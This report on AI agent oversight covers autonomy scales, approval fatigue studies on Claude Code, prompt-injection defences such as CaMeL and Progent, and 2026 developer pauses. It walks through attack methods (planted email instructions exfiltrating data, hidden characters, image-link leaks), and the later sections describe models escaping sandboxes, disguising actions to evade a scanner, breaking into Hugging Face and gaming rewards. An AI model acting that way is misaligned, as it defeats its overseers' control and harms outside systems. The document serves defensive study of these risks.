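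*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a group at the oil company ExxonMobil, turns this distinction into a procedure. Each system gets a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. The autonomy level can't exceed the capability level, so a C4 system can operate at A4 or below. Within that limit, reviewers choose a level at which the risk is acceptable, considering how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

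ExxonMobil runs two systems at one level of autonomy below the highest they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone (C4), but a person supervises it and approves consequential repairs (A3), because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers with the roughly 20,000 oilfield reports they review each year. It could carry out tasks (C3) but only gives advice (A2), partly because engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues describe how they chose these levels, but don't measure whether the lower settings prevented any harm.

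The company can also raise or lower the allowed level without reassessing the system's capability. This is convenient, but the system keeps its dangerous ability and can use it if someone raises the level. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that can do it alone.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that developers should never build agents with the highest level of autonomy. The researchers reviewed agent products and writing about them, then considered how greater autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, safety and privacy.

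Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, while others grow as autonomy increases. An inaccurate model with some control may choose the wrong tool, and if it controls many steps, each error can lead to more. But an agent that needs less guidance can also give more help. The researchers conclude that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks, and that a system free to write and run code beyond predefined constraints could override human control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, another 2025 position paper, also opposes full autonomy.

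This argument rests on a review of products and literature, so it doesn't measure how much risk each level adds. It also depends on what counts as full autonomy. At the highest level of the Hugging Face scale, an agent creates and runs new code, while at the highest level of Feng's, the user can only switch the agent off. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs but asks before deleting anything might therefore be at the top of the Hugging Face scale and only at the fourth level of Feng's.

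No one appears to have published a direct reply to the Hugging Face paper, but other researchers accept full autonomy under some conditions. Feng and colleagues suggest that full autonomy may be justified when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, or when the material is so complex that human involvement would introduce errors. Zheng and colleagues allow a system to operate at the limit of its capability if the organisation understands the risks and manages them well.

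A more serious difficulty is that semi-autonomous systems need people who can supervise them. Mitchell and one of her co-authors raise this problem in a later position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). They argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They still want people to supervise agents, but say that developers and deployers must design the work to suit human attention.

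### How much autonomy people give a coding agent

The most detailed evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with customers' own agents. To protect privacy, Anthropic used its Claude models to classify much of this material and didn't inspect the underlying records by hand. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default.

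People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had used it about 750 times. The longest turns also got longer. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The length exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout.

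Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, offers some support for this explanation. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and each one from an expert led to about twelve, so the people who handed over more work were often those who understood it best. Experts' sessions were also more likely to succeed, although a successful session is not necessarily safe.

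Interruptions are weaker evidence of supervision than they seem. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32).

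The same figures could mean that people gradually abandon limits that slow them down. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with work, rather than because they trust the agent more. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and three said they read the requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without review, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

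Claude Code's settings changed in a similar way. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Users can switch between permission modes with a keyboard shortcut.

The February figures can't show how much of the change comes from better supervision and how much from impatience. They may not even reflect changes in individual users' habits. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted a more independent agent from the start. A better test would compare how often experienced and new users notice a planted error.

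### What people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. It defines approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

People who approve nearly all of an agent's requests may still be reviewing them carefully. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all requests. Researchers therefore have to plant dangerous requests and count how many people refuse.

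Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

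Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most subscribers, which in safety-engineering terms replaced a procedural safeguard with an active one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

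These results come from a company that sells the agent and was explaining its decision to ask users for fewer approvals. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were working in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk. But the decline over the session is harder to dismiss, because every tester worked under those conditions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

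### Keeping approval for consequential actions

One response to approval fatigue is to ask people only about actions that could do serious harm. Anthropic's February study estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by customers' agents were irreversible. If that held for one company's agent, its staff would see about eight requests for every thousand actions. They would have more time for each request, but the rule that selects the requests could miss some dangerous actions:

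share of dangerous actions stopped = share that trigger a request × share of those requests that people refuse

If an agent asks for approval of every action, it will ask about all the dangerous ones, but in a long session people might refuse only 5% of those. If it asks rarely, people might refuse 17% of the dangerous actions it asks about, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions. Asking rarely then stops more dangerous actions as long as the agent asks about at least 30% of them (0.30 × 0.17 = 5.1%). Even if it asked about every dangerous action, people would stop only 17%, so they would also have to review the requests much more carefully.

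Choosing which actions need approval is difficult. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents, assuming that each request made the next approval more likely. When the agent asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the rule allowed without approval. Splitting a payment into small pieces always worked unless the rule limited the total, which stopped every such attack. The company with the forged invoice would therefore need to require approval based on new bank accounts and the total paid to each one, as well as large single payments.

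The request also has to show what the action will do. Someone who approves a command to run a file called `setup.py` may not know what the program does. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether the user could recover from the action. For the invoice, a useful request would show that the company has never paid this account before and may not be able to get the money back.

People can also review a plan instead of individual steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests they read plans more closely, though they may just disagree with more of them. A rejected plan also isn't necessarily dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. If the agent departs from the plan, approving the plan offers little protection.

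Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same aim either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are built to look for another route when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the aim. If an employee refuses to let an agent pay an invoice from one company account, the agent may try another account. To prevent this, the refusal would have to cover any payment of that invoice.

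If an agent rarely asks people for decisions, they could also get worse at making them. Bainbridge's irony applies, because someone who handles only exceptions gets little practice with the ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers rotate the people who supervise agents, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills. They also want agents to pause at important points in a way that makes people think before continuing. These proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation and still need testing with people who supervise AI agents.

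### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch the system for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or reverse its decisions. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

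These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, the rules would probably not cover an agent that only pays invoices, since the high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Liu and colleagues note that the EU wrote the Act before agents were common.

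Singapore's government published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and to define the points at which a person must approve the agent's actions.

Neither document requires a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making them safer, and that regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment suggests that people required to approve every action would often do so carelessly. Mitchell and colleagues criticise official frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do with little discussion of whether a person could realistically do it at every decision.

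## What does taking away tools and permissions change?

A deployer can take a dangerous action away from an agent by removing a tool, withholding a password or narrowing what a tool will accept. Requiring a person's approval, by contrast, leaves the action available and relies on someone refusing it. Taking the action away can rule out some kinds of harm completely, provided the agent has no other way to get the same result. It can also stop the agent from doing useful work. In one set of banking tasks, a strict design roughly halved the number that agents completed.

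### Absent, checked and isolated actions

People use the word "sandboxing" for several different arrangements, which fail in different ways.

An agent cannot take an action if it has neither a tool that performs it nor a credential, such as a password or access token, that would allow it. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that, depending on its tools, the same model may be able only to read a database in one deployment but to change it in another. If the action really is impossible, no person or system has to recognise a bad request to prevent it. This protection fails when the deployer has overlooked a way for the agent to take the action. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token from an unrelated file.

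An action is checked when the model has the tool but software examines each call and blocks some of them. The check can restrict which data the tool reaches, such as one collection of documents, or which values it accepts. Safin and Balta recommend building the check into the tool, so that it works even when the model attempts a forbidden call. A check fails when its rule permits something harmful. For example, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there. A check that looks only at the credential will let through a harmful call made with a valid one.

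An action is isolated if the agent can perform it only in a separate environment, such as a disposable computer with no live data, where it can delete every file without hurting anyone. Isolation fails when the agent can still affect things outside that environment. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives an example in which the environment permits outgoing email, so an agent that follows a planted instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. Isolation also failed in several evaluations of AI agents in 2026.

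### An email assistant that can no longer send

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send messages. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes how an attacker could misuse it:

1. The attacker sends the user a spam email containing instructions meant for the assistant.
2. The user asks for a summary of unread messages, and the assistant reads the spam along with everything else. The model may mistake the attacker's text for an instruction it should follow.
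3. The assistant gathers private messages from the inbox.
4. It sends them to the attacker.

The assistant needs the same abilities for its ordinary work, so each step of the attack can look normal. The attacker could also have the assistant send fraudulent messages to the user's friends.

Now suppose the deployer removes the sending tool and only lets the assistant write drafts. The first three steps can still happen, but the assistant can't email the stolen messages to anyone. It also can't contact the user's friends without the user's help.

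The assistant can still give a false summary, leave out an urgent message, or write a harmful draft for the user to send, such as one asking a colleague to ignore a security alert. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a reply could carry confidential information in invisible characters, so even a careful user might miss it.

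Data may leak even when the model has no tool for sending it. Some chat programs automatically load any image that the model's answer links to, and the image's web address can contain private data. Loading the image sends that data to whoever runs the website, so the deployer also has to disable automatic image loading.

Meta generalises from such attacks to a rule for designing agents. Until developers can reliably detect planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

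- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The email assistant could satisfy this rule by reading messages only from trusted senders, by working in a test inbox with no private data, or by sending only to trusted recipients. Each option removes a different ability. For instance, an assistant that ignores strangers can't handle enquiries from new customers. An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

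If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person to supervise the agent, or another reliable check on it. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. PocketOS's agent made such a mistake with no attacker involved, using only its access to a live system and its power to change it.

### Why a command line reopens the action space

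A command line runs whatever instructions someone types into it. An agent can use it to read, copy and delete files, install programs and send data over a network. Taking away an agent's email tool therefore limits what it can do very little if it still has a command line and an internet connection.

Allowing only certain commands may not be enough to prevent harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files with one command that finds files and another that moves them. Text planted by an attacker could lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The assistant needs both commands to do its job, and the harm comes from how it combines them.

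*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested restrictions on agents that did everything through a command line. The tasks included fixing software and organising files, and the researchers planted harmful instructions in material the agents would read. They adapted two existing designs. The first, Progent, allows only the actions on a list drawn up for the user's task. These agents had no separate tools to list, so the researchers' software had to split each command into parts and check those. The second design limited where commands could send or write data.

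Neither restriction measurably reduced successful attacks on any of five models. The only clear change was an increase in the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 6.5% to 27.1% with Progent. The 6.5% figure may be misleading because a spending limit had cut short this model's runs in the main benchmark. Progent also reduced task completion by 64 to 75% in three of the four models for which the researchers recorded it.

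Nguyen and colleagues caution that these results apply only to their own adaptations. Still, the results illustrate how hard it is to check a general tool. Many different commands can copy a file, and the same command may be harmless for one file and harmful for another.

Training the model to resist planted instructions did more to prevent successful attacks in this setting. Attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time against a model with 70 billion weights, and 7.8% of the time against a version with this training. The trained model could still have carried out the planted instructions, but it followed them less often.

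The researchers also repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which give agents separate tools for different jobs. Only 22% worked again. This doesn't prove that separate tools are safer, because some attacks that had worked once would probably have failed on a second attempt even in the original setup. One model, GPT-4o-mini, also completed only 14 to 21% of its legitimate tasks in these programs, so some attacks on it may have failed simply because it got less done.

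### Reversibility belongs to the action

Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the tool does and how hard that is to undo in practice. Who has to approve the action is a separate choice about autonomy. For example, having a person approve a payment to a fraudster doesn't make the money easier to recover.

They grade what an agent can do, which they call its agency, on five levels:

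1. It works only with text that someone gives it.
2. It uses safe local tools with no access to external systems.
3. It reads outside sources but can't change them.
4. It makes changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

An agent that makes payments is at the fifth level even if someone approves each payment. To lower the level, the deployer has to change the action. One method is write staging, in which the agent writes to a draft or pending record that someone can discard if it's wrong, and the real record changes only after a further step. For email, this means replacing "send" with "draft". Railway's 48-hour wait has a similar effect on deletions.

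The same kind of action can be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that saves changes to a software project, where people can restore an earlier version, with one that sends control commands to a chemical process.

Safin and Balta's own example shows how difficult the grading can be. In it, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. They place sending these emails at the fourth level, partly because the recipients can correct mistakes. That is reasonable if a misdirected document only needs to be forwarded. But if it contains personal information, forwarding it doesn't undo the disclosure. The grade should therefore reflect the worst message the tool will send, as well as the usual one.

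### Designs that separate reading from acting

Some designs let an agent keep powerful tools but prevent untrusted text from controlling them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six:

- Action selector: the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service assistant might be able to send a link to the customer's last order, but not write its own database query.
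- Plan then execute: the model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A planted calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't add another action.
- Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can pass itself off as an invoice but can't affect how the agent treats other files.
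- Dual LLM: one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's answers under placeholder names, and the planner uses those names without seeing what they stand for.
- Code then execute: the planner writes a complete program that calls the tools and, where necessary, the model that reads untrusted text.
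- Context minimisation: the software turns a user's request into something like a database query, then deletes the original wording so that it can't influence the final answer.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines a program of this kind with checks on where data came from. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe how it works and test it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a private report to the address in Ben's latest email:

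1. The planning model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the report.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It can't call any tools.
3. As the program runs, software labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before sending, the software compares the labels with a policy. If the policy forbids sending private files to an address taken from an email, the software blocks the call.

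Instructions planted in Ben's email can't add a step to the program, but they could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The policy would stop the report from going there, but it would also stop it from going to Ben's real address, so the user's legitimate request would fail.

The checks also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret when secret data cause the program to change it, but not when secret data cause the program to leave it unchanged. An outsider who sees the unchanged value could learn, for example, that a bank balance is above a certain figure. CaMeL also reruns failed programs, but its tracking of secret data does not cover the component that reruns them. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact, so repeated runs could reveal an entire secret.

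A plan can also let someone else control the agent, which it was meant to prevent. In one test with the policy checks off, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on what the file said. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the agent's actions, much as if they had a command line.

### The cost in completed tasks

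One objection to all these restrictions is that a useful agent needs broad access, and the measurements partly support it. People want an email assistant to act on what other people write, and a coding agent to run programs that nobody listed in advance.

Several studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks, some with instructions planted in the material they read. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ten defences on five models. CaMeL protected the agents best overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the models. DRIFT, which limits an agent to tool calls that follow from the user's request, also reduced task completion considerably. The table compares some of these reductions with those from other tests.

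| Restriction | Tasks and model | Completed without it | Completed with it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's policy checks | Banking, two models | About 75% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| DRIFT | AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 45.6% | Ma and colleagues |
| CaMeL-style check | Command line, GPT-4o-mini | 54.0% | 31.5% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Adapted Progent | Command line, GPT-4o-mini | 54.0% | 17.0% | Nguyen and colleagues |
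| Adapted Progent | Command line, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.5% | 25.5% | Nguyen and colleagues |

The command-line figures come from runs with planted instructions and the other figures from runs without them, so the table is better for comparing each restriction with its own baseline than for ranking the designs.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) is less critical, calling CaMeL's performance loss on AgentDojo "comparatively modest" and predicting that it will shrink as models get better at planning. The difference may come from the tasks and policies. Garby and colleagues tested only 16 banking tasks, so each one accounts for more than six percentage points. But they also report a similar loss for another system, TypeGuard, whose policies reduced the workplace-messaging tasks it completed from 15 to 8 out of 21. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

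Much of CaMeL's protection in the banking tests came from separating planning from reading, which prevents fewer tasks from being completed than the policy checks do. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would not normally contain. In the other 47, the plan might contain every action the attack needed. Even in those cases, CaMeL with one model and no policy checks resisted 138 of 141 attempts. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed half as many tasks. These attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapted to the design might succeed more often without the checks.

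Garby and colleagues built an agent to try to recover the lost tasks. Its planner can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted, but only before it reads any. The agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and only two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding the agent to trust the file stopped the attack but made the user's task impossible.

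Requests that let outside text determine the agent's actions are risky more generally. Attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user asked for something like "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 43 to 64% for more specific requests. Progent, DRIFT and a newer design called ROPE, which some of Ma's team also developed, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. For many of the vague requests, Progent and DRIFT did this by allowing only read-only tools, so the agent couldn't do the parts of the list that required changing anything.

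Removing a permission reduces an agent's usefulness much less when the user's task doesn't need that permission. Progent lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo, where each tool has a defined purpose, but three models that worked through a command line lost most of the tasks they had completed without it. The models and versions of Progent differed, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little from planning its actions first, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. They recommend building agents for particular applications instead of trying to secure one that can do anything.

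A coding agent is harder to restrict in this way. In the safest version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the agent sees only a formal list of the available functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters and no explanations or examples. It never reads other people's code or documentation directly. They expect these limits to make the agent less useful, but did not measure how many programming tasks it could still complete.

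## What happened when developers turned their systems down in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or restricted work with their most capable models, often after a model had done something nobody had authorised. Most of these measures ended within weeks, and the work usually resumed with closer monitoring. OpenAI's decision to train its most advanced models without access to the live internet has lasted longer.

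### A model that looked for ways around its limits

In the first half of the year, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of an experimental model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what went wrong.

In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to publish them on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped at this point, but this one spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

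In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner. OpenAI says that controls which judge one action at a time can miss this behavior, because each step may look acceptable.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and began restoring limited access several weeks before 20 July. It did not say how long the pause lasted. Before restoring access, it turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then decides whether the model may continue, so this safeguard still depends partly on the user's attention.

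OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems too lenient for one case, in which the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out before it could run.

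OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access resumed. But a few weeks is a short trial, and staff might not know about evasions the monitor missed. The company called the first version deliberately conservative and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

### Hugging Face and the August pauses

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. The agents were taking part in cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI traces the incident mainly to an internal research model. OpenAI (2026) explained in an update on 28 July that the test environment gave the agents no direct internet access, so they had found their own way out. METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe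 limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on the company's own technical account, that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

OpenAI responded with four reductions, most of which it described on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

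- It deactivated and encrypted the research model and withdrew it from research use.
- It stopped its most capable models from working in research computing clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the other work case by case.
- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release.
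- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

Apart from the break-in, OpenAI was also responding to the possible cyber capabilities of Astra, a forthcoming model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the break-in, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

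When training resumed, OpenAI required stronger isolation, tighter network controls and much wider monitoring. It had previously focused its monitoring on staff use of its most capable models and on the training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run with tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

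OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent taking two actions a second could take 7,200 actions in that hour, so the isolation has to contain it until the run is paused.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it covers. With a fixed supply of computing power, that leaves about 17% less for the work (1 − 1/1.2). OpenAI also says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" in its research.

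### Anthropic's halted tests and training

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The testers had told the models they were offline, but an outside company's misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that was meant to give it internet access.

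Anthropic then paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. Both had resumed by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic now asks outside testers to cut the test environment off from the internet by default, check it before each evaluation, state what the model may do, and monitor each run in real time. In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

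Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, and the company had added a similar classifier to these environments. Some stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others needed a better version of the classifier.

Anthropic had made other reductions earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of those in use, and fixed them before reinstating them. Around then, Gizmodo reports, Anthropic also announced that it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of cyber risks. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev blog post critical of the company,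 chief executive Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both left security gaps around evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in its security work in the spring, especially those run by other organisations. Testers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to measure what it can do, so isolation matters more during a test than in ordinary use.

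### A restricted release of Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*, the first of its models to receive that rating. It released the model within days as GPT-6 Astra. It planned to reserve advanced cyber work for a small group of testers at first, then widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This limits who can use the model's strongest cyber abilities without removing them from the model.

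Other users get a version that refuses more. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But an attacker who made eight independent attempts against Astra would succeed at least once about half the time. The successful attempt would also have to get past OpenAI's separate classifiers.

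OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Unlike the access restriction, this is a difference in how the models behave. But OpenAI already knew which failure to look for, so the result may not hold for failures it hasn't yet seen.

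OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intends, and planned to keep adjusting them.

### The September pause and the move offline

About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It then paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models.

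Early news reports gave a different reason for the pause. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI later linked the pause to the configuration error and said it lasted 11 days, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause must have begun around 20 September, several days before the disclosure. OpenAI may have extended the pause after that disclosure.

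Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reports finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes.

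OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents use a stored collection of web pages instead of live sites and keep the browsers and coding tools they need. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation, so it may lose little useful work. This is the year's closest equivalent to running an industrial plant under milder conditions, because the work continues but a misbehaving agent should be able to reach much less.

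The restriction was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not explained what would be enough. OpenAI was also still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. Exame cites a Wall Street Journal report that the newer model had done worse in safety tests.

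### Anthropic's November delays

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

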